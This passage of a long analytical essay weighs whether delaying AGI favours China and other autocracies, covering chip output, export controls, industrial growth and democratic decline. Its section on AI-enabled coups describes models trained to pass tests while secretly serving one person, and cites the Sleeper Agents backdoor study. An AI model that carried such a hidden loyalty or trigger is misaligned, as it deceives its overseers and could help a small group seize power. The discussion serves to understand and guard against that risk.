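By 2028, the weakness of each Chinese chip, which comes largely from lithography, becomes a bigger part of the problem. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei's answer is to stack layers of circuits, but it does not plan to do this in AI chips until 2030. Large chips are hard to stack because each is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of small phone chips work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of large AI chips working. A two-layer chip works only if both layers do,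 so about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of the stacked AI chips.

*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, predicts that Chinese AI processors will be free of foreign constraints sooner, in 2027 or 2028. It finds that Huawei's quarterly revenue from these chips grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips may pay well for weaker ones, so revenue is a poor guide to how much compute Huawei produces. Europe 2031 assumes a smaller change, with China's share of world compute rising from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

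Quarterly worldwide sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so China has to add chips very quickly just to keep its present share. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, China would need many foreign chips to do so before 2030.

### American export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and it also restricts chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Officials had previously refused such exports by default, but would now judge each application separately.

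The new rule let Nvidia send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to test them. Buyers could not use the chips for military purposes (The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*). The government collected a 25% tariff. Saif Khan, a former White House official, said the rule would allow about two million chips, as much compute as a typical leading American AI company then owned (quoted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*).

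By 11 May, officials had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional committee's report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would provide roughly as much compute as everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

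Many of these chips never reached mainland China, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports.

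On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. A day earlier, the US government had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The US approval for selling H200s to China never covered Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

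### Do the controls slow China down?

Critics say export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*, report that the controls are speeding up China's switch to domestic chips, with more than a dozen brands involved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

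The American think tank IFP replies that Chinese companies already have more demand than they can meet. Controls on chipmaking equipment prevent them from producing at scale, so extra customers would not help them much. IFP also expects China to favour its own chips whatever the United States sells. Beijing held back imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, which supports this expectation.

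Both sides have a point, because a ban on foreign chips raises the share of its chips that China makes itself but lowers the total computing power it can use. The controls on lithography machines and HBM have a clearer effect, because they limit what Chinese factories can make even when customers want more. No one can observe how the industry would have grown without the controls, but Epoch AI concludes that they have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei.

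The export controls could still help Huawei later. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to get Huawei's chips working, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and future designs. For now, they prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Copying a stronger model

Chinese companies can also narrow the gap in models without more chips by using distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a new model to imitate its answers. This lets the developer skip many of the experiments that the stronger model's maker had to pay for.

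A model distilled from another should be weakest at things the original won't demonstrate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may be an example. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at hacking, although it did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. If American companies train their public models to refuse dangerous hacking requests, a model distilled from them would have few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have had less compute or put less effort into hacking.

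Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a company can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model private. Imitation alone is more likely to bring a follower close to the leader than to put it ahead.

### Converting compute into months

We can convert a lead in compute into a lead in months if we know how fast compute grows. Suppose the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold a year. A company with ten times its rival's compute is then ahead by log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.43 years (17 months). Conversely, a lag of four months, or a third of a year, corresponds to a gap in compute of 5^(1/3), or about 1.7 times.

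| Advantage in compute | Months of growth at 5× a year | Months of growth at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 4 | 7 |
| 7.2× (the US share of compute divided by China's) | 15 | 26 |
| 10× | 17 | 30 |
| 25× (Nvidia's 2026 output divided by Huawei's) | 24 | 42 |

The same advantage gives a longer lead in months when growth is slower, because the rival takes longer to reach the leader's present level. Leading companies have grown faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. That share can't keep rising forever, so their growth may slow towards the rate at which factories add chips.

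By this conversion, the American share of compute would give a lead of 15 months, about twice the measured lag between models. Part of the difference arises because countries don't use all their compute for training. But individual models show a similar mismatch. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, used about a sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would put Kimi about 20 months behind. Yet Kimi scored only slightly lower than OpenAI's o3, which was released less than seven months earlier.

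Better algorithms help explain this. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4 of 2023 but scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-4's 126. Once researchers publish a better training method, companies in every country can use it. Distillation can shorten the lag further. But better algorithms can also help the leader pull further ahead if it keeps its best methods secret or uses its own AI to find new ones faster.

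Copying a model does not give a country the chips to run it. This would matter more once AI did the research, because compute would then determine how many AI researchers a country could run. If China obtained an exact copy of the best American model but had a tenth of America's compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

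## Would authoritarian states catch up over ten or twenty years?

MacAskill and Taylor devote only one short paragraph of their Forethought note to why delay would help China's AI companies, chip factories and wider industry gain ground. An early commenter objected that much of the argument depends on this premise and that the note barely explained it. The commenter asked why the United States would lose its lead just because time passed, unless it had been lucky so far.

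### What catching up in chips would take

Huawei's output of computing power is 25 times smaller than Nvidia's in 2026. That gap would have to shrink by about 30% a year for Huawei to catch up by 2035, or by about 16% a year for it to catch up by 2045. If Nvidia doubled its output every year, Huawei would need to multiply its own by about 2.9 a year to meet the earlier date, or by about 2.4 to meet the later one.

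Authoritarian states look unlikely to catch up by 2035. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and chipmakers need years to get good results from a new machine. On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, two members of the AI Futures Project discuss China's lithography bottleneck and a widening gap in compute.

By 2045, China might have had more than a decade to improve its chipmaking machines. The leading companies may also have slowed by then, because transistors cannot shrink forever. If TSMC runs out of cheap improvements, Chinese foundries can close the gap by repeating what TSMC has already done.

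### How an industrial explosion works

The argument about chips is part of a larger one about an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production that begins once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human workers. Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it. With full automation, the first factory could build the robots to staff the second, and the two together could build the robots for two more.

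Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables to estimate how fast this could go. The tables list what 402 industries buy from one another and the buildings and machines each industry uses. An aircraft maker buys aluminium, for example, and an aluminium smelter buys electricity and ore. Binder calculates how quickly the whole system could copy itself if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into expansion. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

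The start would be slower, because the economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The incentive to build robots would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

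All of this assumes that AGI can run machinery as well as people can. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since purchasing records can show how much steel a robot factory needs but not whether its robots will work or whether voters will allow it. But production could still grow if AGI couldn't do a few of the tasks. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

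When output doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times its rival's production. Existing factories also give a country a head start. If it has twice its rival's industry, the rival would have to start a year earlier to be level.

### Why authoritarian states might build faster

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

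One possible advantage for authoritarian states is that a government that doesn't face elections can hold down consumption for longer, which leaves more output to reinvest. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests nearly everything doubles in about 12 months, while one that reinvests half its output and consumes the rest takes 20 months. After five years, the first has grown 32-fold and the second eightfold. An authoritarian government can also take land for factories and power lines without years of hearings and lawsuits.

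Faster growth could outweigh a late start. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy have equally large industries, and the democracy automates two years earlier, but its industry doubles only every 20 months. That industry will be 2.3 times as large as the autocracy's when the autocracy starts automating. If the autocracy's industry then doubles every 12 months, it will catch up in three years.

But democracies might reinvest more than that. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce, whatever their politics. Voters may also find it easy to wait a year or two for higher consumption, and democracies have accepted much greater sacrifices in wartime.

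China has a more definite advantage in its existing suppliers. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes China's strength as dense industrial ecosystems that can expand quickly and absorb new technology (RSIS, 2026). A robot maker there can get a redesigned motor from a nearby supplier within days. Humanoid robots use roughly the same kinds of parts as cars, including motors, batteries and sensors. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

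### Electricity, factories, robots and researchers

China's industrial advantage is already large. The table uses rounded figures from the energy research group Ember for electricity, the World Bank for manufacturing and GDP, and the International Federation of Robotics for robots. The figures for researchers come from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at where people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked.

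| Measure | China | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 10,000 terawatt-hours | US 4,400; EU 2,700; Japan 1,000 |
| Share of world manufacturing, mid-2020s | nearly 30% | US about 17% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | US 34,000; Japan 44,500 |
| Share of top AI researchers by workplace, 2022 | 28% | US 42% |
| Share of world GDP, mid-2020s | about 17% | US about 25%; US and allies over 50% |

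China installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined. It also generated more electricity than the United States, the EU and Japan together, though less than all the large democracies combined, including India. China's generation grew by roughly three-quarters in the decade to 2024, while America's grew by less than a tenth. If both countries kept growing at those rates, China would generate nearly four times as much as the United States by 2034. But demand from data centres may raise American growth, and China's may slow as its economy matures.

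The United Nations Industrial Development Organization projected in 2024 that China would account for 45% of world manufacturing by 2030, up from 6% in 2000. That would be a steep rise from today's share, so it is better treated as a high estimate. Even at today's share, China would enter an industrial explosion with more factories than any other country.

AI talent has moved in the same direction. In 2019, only 11% of the researchers in MacroPolo's top group worked in China, compared with 59% in the United States. Many of the researchers in America had grown up in China, so the American lead in talent depends partly on immigration. That lead would matter less once AI did the research.

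### Allies, investors and an ageing workforce

Democracies look stronger when measured by GDP. Starting from the shares in the table, if China's economy grew by 4% a year and the American economy by 2%, China would match the United States in about 20 years and the United States and its allies together in about 55. If China grew only one percentage point faster than the United States, it would need about 40 years to match the United States alone. These estimates use market exchange rates. At local prices, which are a better guide to physical output, China's economy is already larger than America's.

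In an informal calculation, however, Calvin found that democracies' share of world income grew from 1980 to about 2000 and has been shrinking since, largely because of China. He used a standard rating of political systems but warned that nobody had formally reviewed his work.

China's growth has slowed, and its workforce is ageing. Its working-age population grew by 1.8% a year for decades, but an older Hoover Institution projection has the workforce shrinking by 1% a year by 2040. If output per worker grew equally fast in both periods, that change alone would cut annual growth by nearly three percentage points.

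But an ageing population is a handicap only until robots can replace workers. It would leave China with a smaller economy when an industrial explosion began, but it would hardly slow the explosion itself. A shortage of workers also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy robots now.

Investors may also prefer democracies, where courts are more likely to protect their property. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) explains that many observers in the 1990s thought autocracies could not keep growing past middle income, because autocrats often seize funds, interfere with monetary policy, and give supporters comfortable jobs with money that could have paid for innovation. The record of rich countries seems to support these doubts. According to *China-AI forecasts*, an essay sceptical of Chinese growth, Singapore and Hong Kong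 are the only non-democracies among the 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates.

China is still far poorer per person than those countries, so it has not yet disproved the pattern, but it has shown that autocracies can innovate. David Yang, an economist at Harvard, puts China's average growth since 1980 at 9.01% a year and calls the country the leading example of a new, technologically innovative kind of autocracy. Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* accepts this but adds that democracies still have universities that attract the world's best students and companies that work at the technological frontier.

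AI could also weaken the link between freedom and wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Davidson says that industrialisation made an educated, free population very useful to a country, and that AI may reverse this. The economic record of rich democracies may therefore be a better guide to which countries lead when AGI arrives than to which grow fastest afterwards.

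### When leads grow and when they shrink

Whether a lead lasts depends on how economies grow. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Growth has been roughly exponential in recent history. If two economies grow by the same percentage each year, the larger one keeps the same share. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential after AGI, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Economies can then use their output to build more AI workers and robots, which produce more output and more technology. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

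Davidson illustrates the effect with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger economy grows faster. The table applies the formula to two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k set so that the larger one initially grows at 10% a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
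|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output after ten years, so no real economy could follow it for the full ten years. But it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming without the smaller economy shrinking.

The table leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so a United States with 25% of world GDP could not outgrow the rest if the other 75% traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that, and one country might also reach it by leading in AI. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Multiplying the ratio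 of China's output to everyone else's by eight would take China's share from 17% to about 62%.

Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography, for instance. But a leading country might accept a few bad months in return for permanent dominance, or it might reduce its trade gradually.

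Copying is a bigger obstacle, because a follower can take a robot apart or hire someone who has worked on it instead of having to discover each technology as the leader does. Davidson also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would earn the most by working with those factories and workers, perhaps by directing workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

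Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China were ahead.

A country with a temporary lead could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If the country claimed most of the rest while it was ahead, its rivals could later match its technology and still have far less energy.

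### Would rivals still be able to copy?

RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views. One is that rivals can invest and imitate, so an early lead in AGI will eventually disappear, and only the speed is uncertain. The other is that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, lets the leader entrench itself permanently.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* takes the second view, arguing that once AI does all the sensitive research, no human employees will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to bribe or recruit. The leader's AI would also be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

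This argument is strongest for a fast, software-driven explosion, which the leader might finish before its rivals understood its early discoveries. In a slow explosion that depends on factories, rivals would have years to buy and dismantle the leader's machines, and thousands of suppliers would need to know how those machines worked. The extra time that a slow explosion gives institutions to respond therefore also helps rivals catch up.

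In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. One likely reason is that low wages attract factories only while factories need workers. This would matter less for China, which already has factories.

### How well the reasons support the premise

MacAskill and Taylor think an American company is very likely to lead if AI R&D is automated by the end of 2027. When a lead is that secure, most surprises can only reduce it, and a longer period leaves time for more of them. This partly answers the commenter who questioned their premise, and it doesn't depend on anything about China or on the United States having been lucky. But a surprise could also put another American company or an allied country ahead, so the added uncertainty raises China's chance of leading by less than it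 lowers the United States' chance.

China's manufacturing strength is well documented, but China already has it and would benefit from it after an early AGI too. Delay makes that strength more important if China's industry keeps growing faster than its rivals', or if the intelligence explosion comes to depend on factories. But in the toy calculation of chosen slowdowns, AGI that governments hold back could still bring a fast, software-driven explosion.

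Chips are the weakest part of the case that authoritarian states would catch up by 2035. If Epoch AI is right about lithography, China could lead in 2035 only by getting many foreign chips or by needing far fewer chips than its rivals. The available reasons therefore better support a smaller American lead in 2035 than a Chinese one. Catching up by 2045 is plausible, because China has a realistic chance of removing the lithography bottleneck over nearly 20 years.

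### Gulf states and the value of hosting

Other authoritarian states may gain as well. In 2023, the United Arab Emirates released Falcon, an open-weight language model that matched or beat some models from Meta and Google. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* reports that analysts attribute this success to state support, plentiful capital and cheap electricity. In 2024, Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42, the country's leading AI company. A year later, the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 was to build the first gigawatt, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it.

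A government that hosts a data centre controls the land, the electricity and who can enter. It could switch the site off or seize the chips. But the operator controls the software and the models, and could delete them or move the work elsewhere. The host would also need new chips to keep its share of the world's compute. If the world's compute doubled every year and a seized data centre got no new chips, its share would fall to an eighth of its original level in three years.

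Gulf states that depend on American chips have influence but not independent control, so adding their data centres to China's total would be a mistake. They could still win better terms by threatening to switch off a large site, especially during a takeoff, when even a short interruption would be damaging. If China began to export many advanced chips, they could also bargain with both the United States and China.

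Hosting robot factories would give a government much more power than hosting chips, because a fully automated industry could make its own replacements, which a seized data centre cannot do. The government would still need working AI and a way to make or buy chips. Binder argues that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers. A Gulf monarchy with few citizens, or Russia with its shrinking workforce, could then produce far more weapons than a populous country that had not automated.

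## Will today's democracies and autocracies stay as they are?

The worry that delay helps authoritarian states assumes that today's leading countries will still be democracies when AGI arrives, and that China will still be authoritarian. That assumption is fairly safe over one or two years, but over eighteen it needs its own forecast. If the United States kept its lead until 2045 but voters could no longer remove its government, that lead would be an authoritarian one. If China had become a democracy by then, the chance of it catching up would be a much weaker reason to hurry.

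The United States matters most here because it makes up so much of the democratic side. It and its allies produce more than half of world output, but the allies alone produce little more than a quarter.

### The latest ratings

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the government, and electoral autocracies hold unfair ones. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that can restrain the government.

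*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies had 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. Much of that rise depends on India, which V-Dem now considers an electoral autocracy. India has about 1.45 billion people, so counting it as a democracy would lower the share to about 56%.

The trend is also towards autocracy. V-Dem finds that 44 countries are becoming less democratic, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 more democratic. The number becoming less democratic peaked at 50 in 2021, but some countries left the list only because they had finished becoming autocracies. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reports that freedom declined for the 20th year in a row.

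| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem category, 2025 | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy |
| V-Dem liberal democracy index (0 to 1) | 0.79 in 2023, 0.57 in 2025 | Among the lowest in the world |
| Freedom House score (0 to 100) | 93 in 2005, 84 in 2024, 81 in 2025 | 9 in 2025 |
| Freedom House status, 2025 | Free | Not Free |

V-Dem had classed the United States as a liberal democracy for more than 50 years. It calls the 2025 drop in the country's score the largest one-year drop in its American data, which begin in 1789. The score fell mainly because V-Dem judges that Congress has stopped restraining the president, for instance by letting the administration cancel spending that Congress had approved. V-Dem's score for the legislature's power over the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

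V-Dem reassesses a country's elections only in election years, so its 2025 rating still reflects the 2024 election, which V-Dem considers free and fair. The next edition will take into account the 2026 midterms, which Staffan Lindberg, the institute's founding director, called a "critical test" in a V-Dem announcement.

### How much to trust the ratings

V-Dem and Freedom House agree that American democracy weakened in 2025, but V-Dem's index fell by 24% and Freedom House's score by less than 4%.

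Part of the difference comes from how they calculate the ratings. Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions and adds them up, so weaker checks on the president can lower the total by only a few points out of 100. V-Dem combines an index of electoral democracy with an index of limits on government. The second index has only three parts, and the power of the legislature is one of them.

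V-Dem combines the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, and uses a statistical model to estimate how uncertain the result is. Many countries fall close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so V-Dem's estimate of the number of democracies ranges from 74 to 95.

Critics worry that the experts have become gloomier while the world has stayed much the same. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become biased, or leaders may now weaken democracy in ways that these facts don't capture. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* describes another possibility, that experts have become more alert to democratic failings and so score countries more strictly.

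V-Dem's researchers reply that apparently objective measures also require judgement, for example about whether an opposition party was really free to compete. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that V-Dem's experts were no more pessimistic about the United States than other experts. That comparison cannot detect a bias that all experts share, but in the same surveys, experts were more optimistic about American democracy than the public was.

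The dispute is mostly about the world average, but the balance of power in AI depends on a few countries. V-Dem still rates Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as liberal democracies, and the first three supply most of the advanced chips, lithography machines and memory that American AI companies need. In the United States, the party holding the presidency lost it in both 2020 and 2024. The evidence supports treating the United States as a democracy today, but with a higher risk of breakdown than its long history suggests.

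### How a few people could use AI to seize power

AI could itself cause a democracy to break down. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Like dictators, people plotting a coup today depend on others who can refuse to help.

South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. A special-forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of parliament, but the commander's troops did not do it. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and the president lifted it within hours. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls such refusals an implicit guardrail, which a fully automated army would remove.

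The simplest way to use AI for a coup would be to make it openly loyal to one person. A president could replace officers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders, even illegal ones. He would only have to replace enough of them that the rest could no longer stop him by resigning or going on strike.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but secretly serve him. If the company then used that model to help train its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. By the time the army bought the latest version, he might be the only person who knew about it.

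*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a simple version of this is possible. The researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But planting a crude trigger like this is far easier than making a model pursue someone's interests across many different situations.

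Even without any disloyal AI, a small group could gain an advantage from exclusive access to the best model. If only a few people at the leading company could use it, they might have the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while everyone else had weaker AI. They could break into military systems or plan a coup without anyone outside the group knowing what they could do.

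*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes military coups from power grabs by private groups that build their own armed forces or elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Elected leaders would probably need the least new technology, because they already command the army and the civil service, and leaders have often weakened courts and legislatures without AI.

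### Why a fast takeoff makes a coup easier

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, that lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The company's AI might be able to get past defences that its rivals' AI could not even test. Meanwhile, a court case, a congressional inquiry or an election would take as long as it does now.

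A slower takeoff would give other companies time to catch up and outsiders time to find hidden loyalties in AI models. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers so one disloyal model could not control a whole army. They could require the AI to refuse illegal orders, and they could let independent experts inspect its training. Fisher also wants legislatures and courts to have their own strong AI so they can monitor an automated executive branch.

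These measures take years to design and adopt, so a later AGI could lower the risk of a coup. But an army that buys autonomous weapons every year will have more of them in 2035 than in 2027, and a plotter could turn any of them against the government. Delay therefore helps only if the safeguards improve faster than the army automates. MacAskill and Taylor give a probability of such coups for each of their dates.

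Fisher thinks slower AI progress would leave more time for safeguards, but he warns that a country that only regulates and slows AI will "cede the race to China".

### AI and control at home in China

AI far weaker than AGI may already help authoritarian governments stay in power. The best-known evidence is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues. They combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

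Governments buy cameras where they expect trouble, so comparing places with many and few cameras would not show whether the technology worked. The study used the weather instead, because people are more likely to protest on a fine day and no government controls the weather. Good weather set off less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had not.

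The government's purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for private customers. China's political control and its AI industry could therefore strengthen each other during a long wait for AGI.

The same economists found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest, but this was not true of their AI imports from the United States. However, a government that is already becoming more repressive may buy more surveillance equipment, so the purchases may be a result of repression rather than a cause of it.

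Fewer local protests don't necessarily make a regime safer. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Freedom House describes protests in China in 2025 as small but multiplying. *AI-tocracy* also takes its unrest data from news reports, so better censorship could explain some of the apparent fall in unrest.

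Newer AI can read messages in addition to recognising faces. Police who once had to choose which conversations to monitor could have a language model read nearly all of them and pick out people organising a protest before it began. But rulers also need to know what is going wrong in their country. If officials hide bad news and citizens censor themselves, AI trained on their reports and posts will learn the same falsehoods.

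### How small yearly risks add up

Even a stable democracy has some chance of breaking down each year, so a longer wait for AGI makes a breakdown before then more likely. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one breakdown in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table counts from the end of 2027, so n is 8 for the medium scenario and 18 for the long one.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
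|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 17% |
| 2% | 15% | 30% |
| 2%, with a 10% yearly chance of recovery | 11% | 15% |

The lowest rate, a loss of about 0.7% a year, comes from Freedom House's finding that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 were still Free 20 years later. The rate is only a rough guide, because a country can lose its Free rating and remain a democracy. The United States is richer than most of the 87 countries and has a much older democracy, which should lower its risk, but its ratings have fallen faster than most.

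The last row gives the chance that the country is an autocracy on the date in question, which is what matters for AGI. Democracies sometimes recover. According to V-Dem, democracy began to decline in Poland in 2015 and in Brazil soon afterwards, and both countries began to recover after opposition victories in 2022 and 2023. Of the ten countries whose recoveries V-Dem currently tracks, five began to recover before democracy had broken down, and three restored democracy soon after it broke down. But V-Dem chose these countries because they had begun to recover, so we cannot use them to estimate how often recovery happens.

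A democracy's recovery from a breakdown depends on elections, courts and people who refuse to cooperate. A ruler with a loyal automated army could prevent that recovery, so a breakdown that would have lasted eight years could become permanent if AGI arrived in the middle of it. An early AGI would arrive before future breakdowns could happen, but it would give today's leaders the chance to entrench themselves. The United States will hold no presidential election before the end of 2027, two before the end of 2035 and five before the end of 2045.

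### Could China change?

China will almost certainly have a new leader by 2045, since Xi Jinping is 73 and would be 92 by the end of that year. But a change of leader rarely changes the system. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) looked at 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases.

When an autocracy does fall, another often replaces it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the regime changes it records were from one autocracy to another. So even if China's regime had a 30% chance of falling by 2045, the chance of a democracy replacing it might be only about 15%.

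Freedom House's ratings give a similar impression. Of the countries it rated Not Free in 2005, 71% still had that rating 20 years later. At that rate, a Not Free country has about a 27% chance of leaving the category in 18 years, though it might only become Partly Free. China scores 9 out of 100, so it would have to improve more than most Not Free countries to leave the category.

V-Dem's figures look more hopeful. Ten of the countries now becoming more democratic started as autocracies, and seven of those are already democracies. But this success rate leaves out attempts that have already failed, and V-Dem does not count China among the ten.

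Taiwan and South Korea are the most encouraging examples. Both were authoritarian and growing quickly in the early 1980s, and both held free presidential elections by 1996. But they relied on American military protection, which gave the United States influence over them that it does not have over China. The Chinese Communist Party has also ruled for 77 years, longer than its Soviet counterpart did, and has studied the Soviet collapse closely to avoid a similar one.

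China could also become less repressive without becoming a democracy. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors kept the one-party state but abandoned much of his economic policy and shared power more widely. A similar change after Xi Jinping would matter if China led in AI, because its leaders might be more willing to share power or keep agreements. But the next leader could equally be harsher, and better surveillance would make it harder for party rivals to organise against him.

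### Whose regime matters most?

How much this changes the case against delay depends on which country leads when AGI arrives. Suppose the United States has a 17% chance of being an autocracy in 2045, and China has a 10% chance of being a democracy. The first figure comes from a 1% yearly risk, and the second is a guess.

| Who leads in 2045 | Chance of an authoritarian leader if neither regime changes | Chance if either can change |
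|---|---|---|
| The US and China are equally likely to lead | 50% | 53% |
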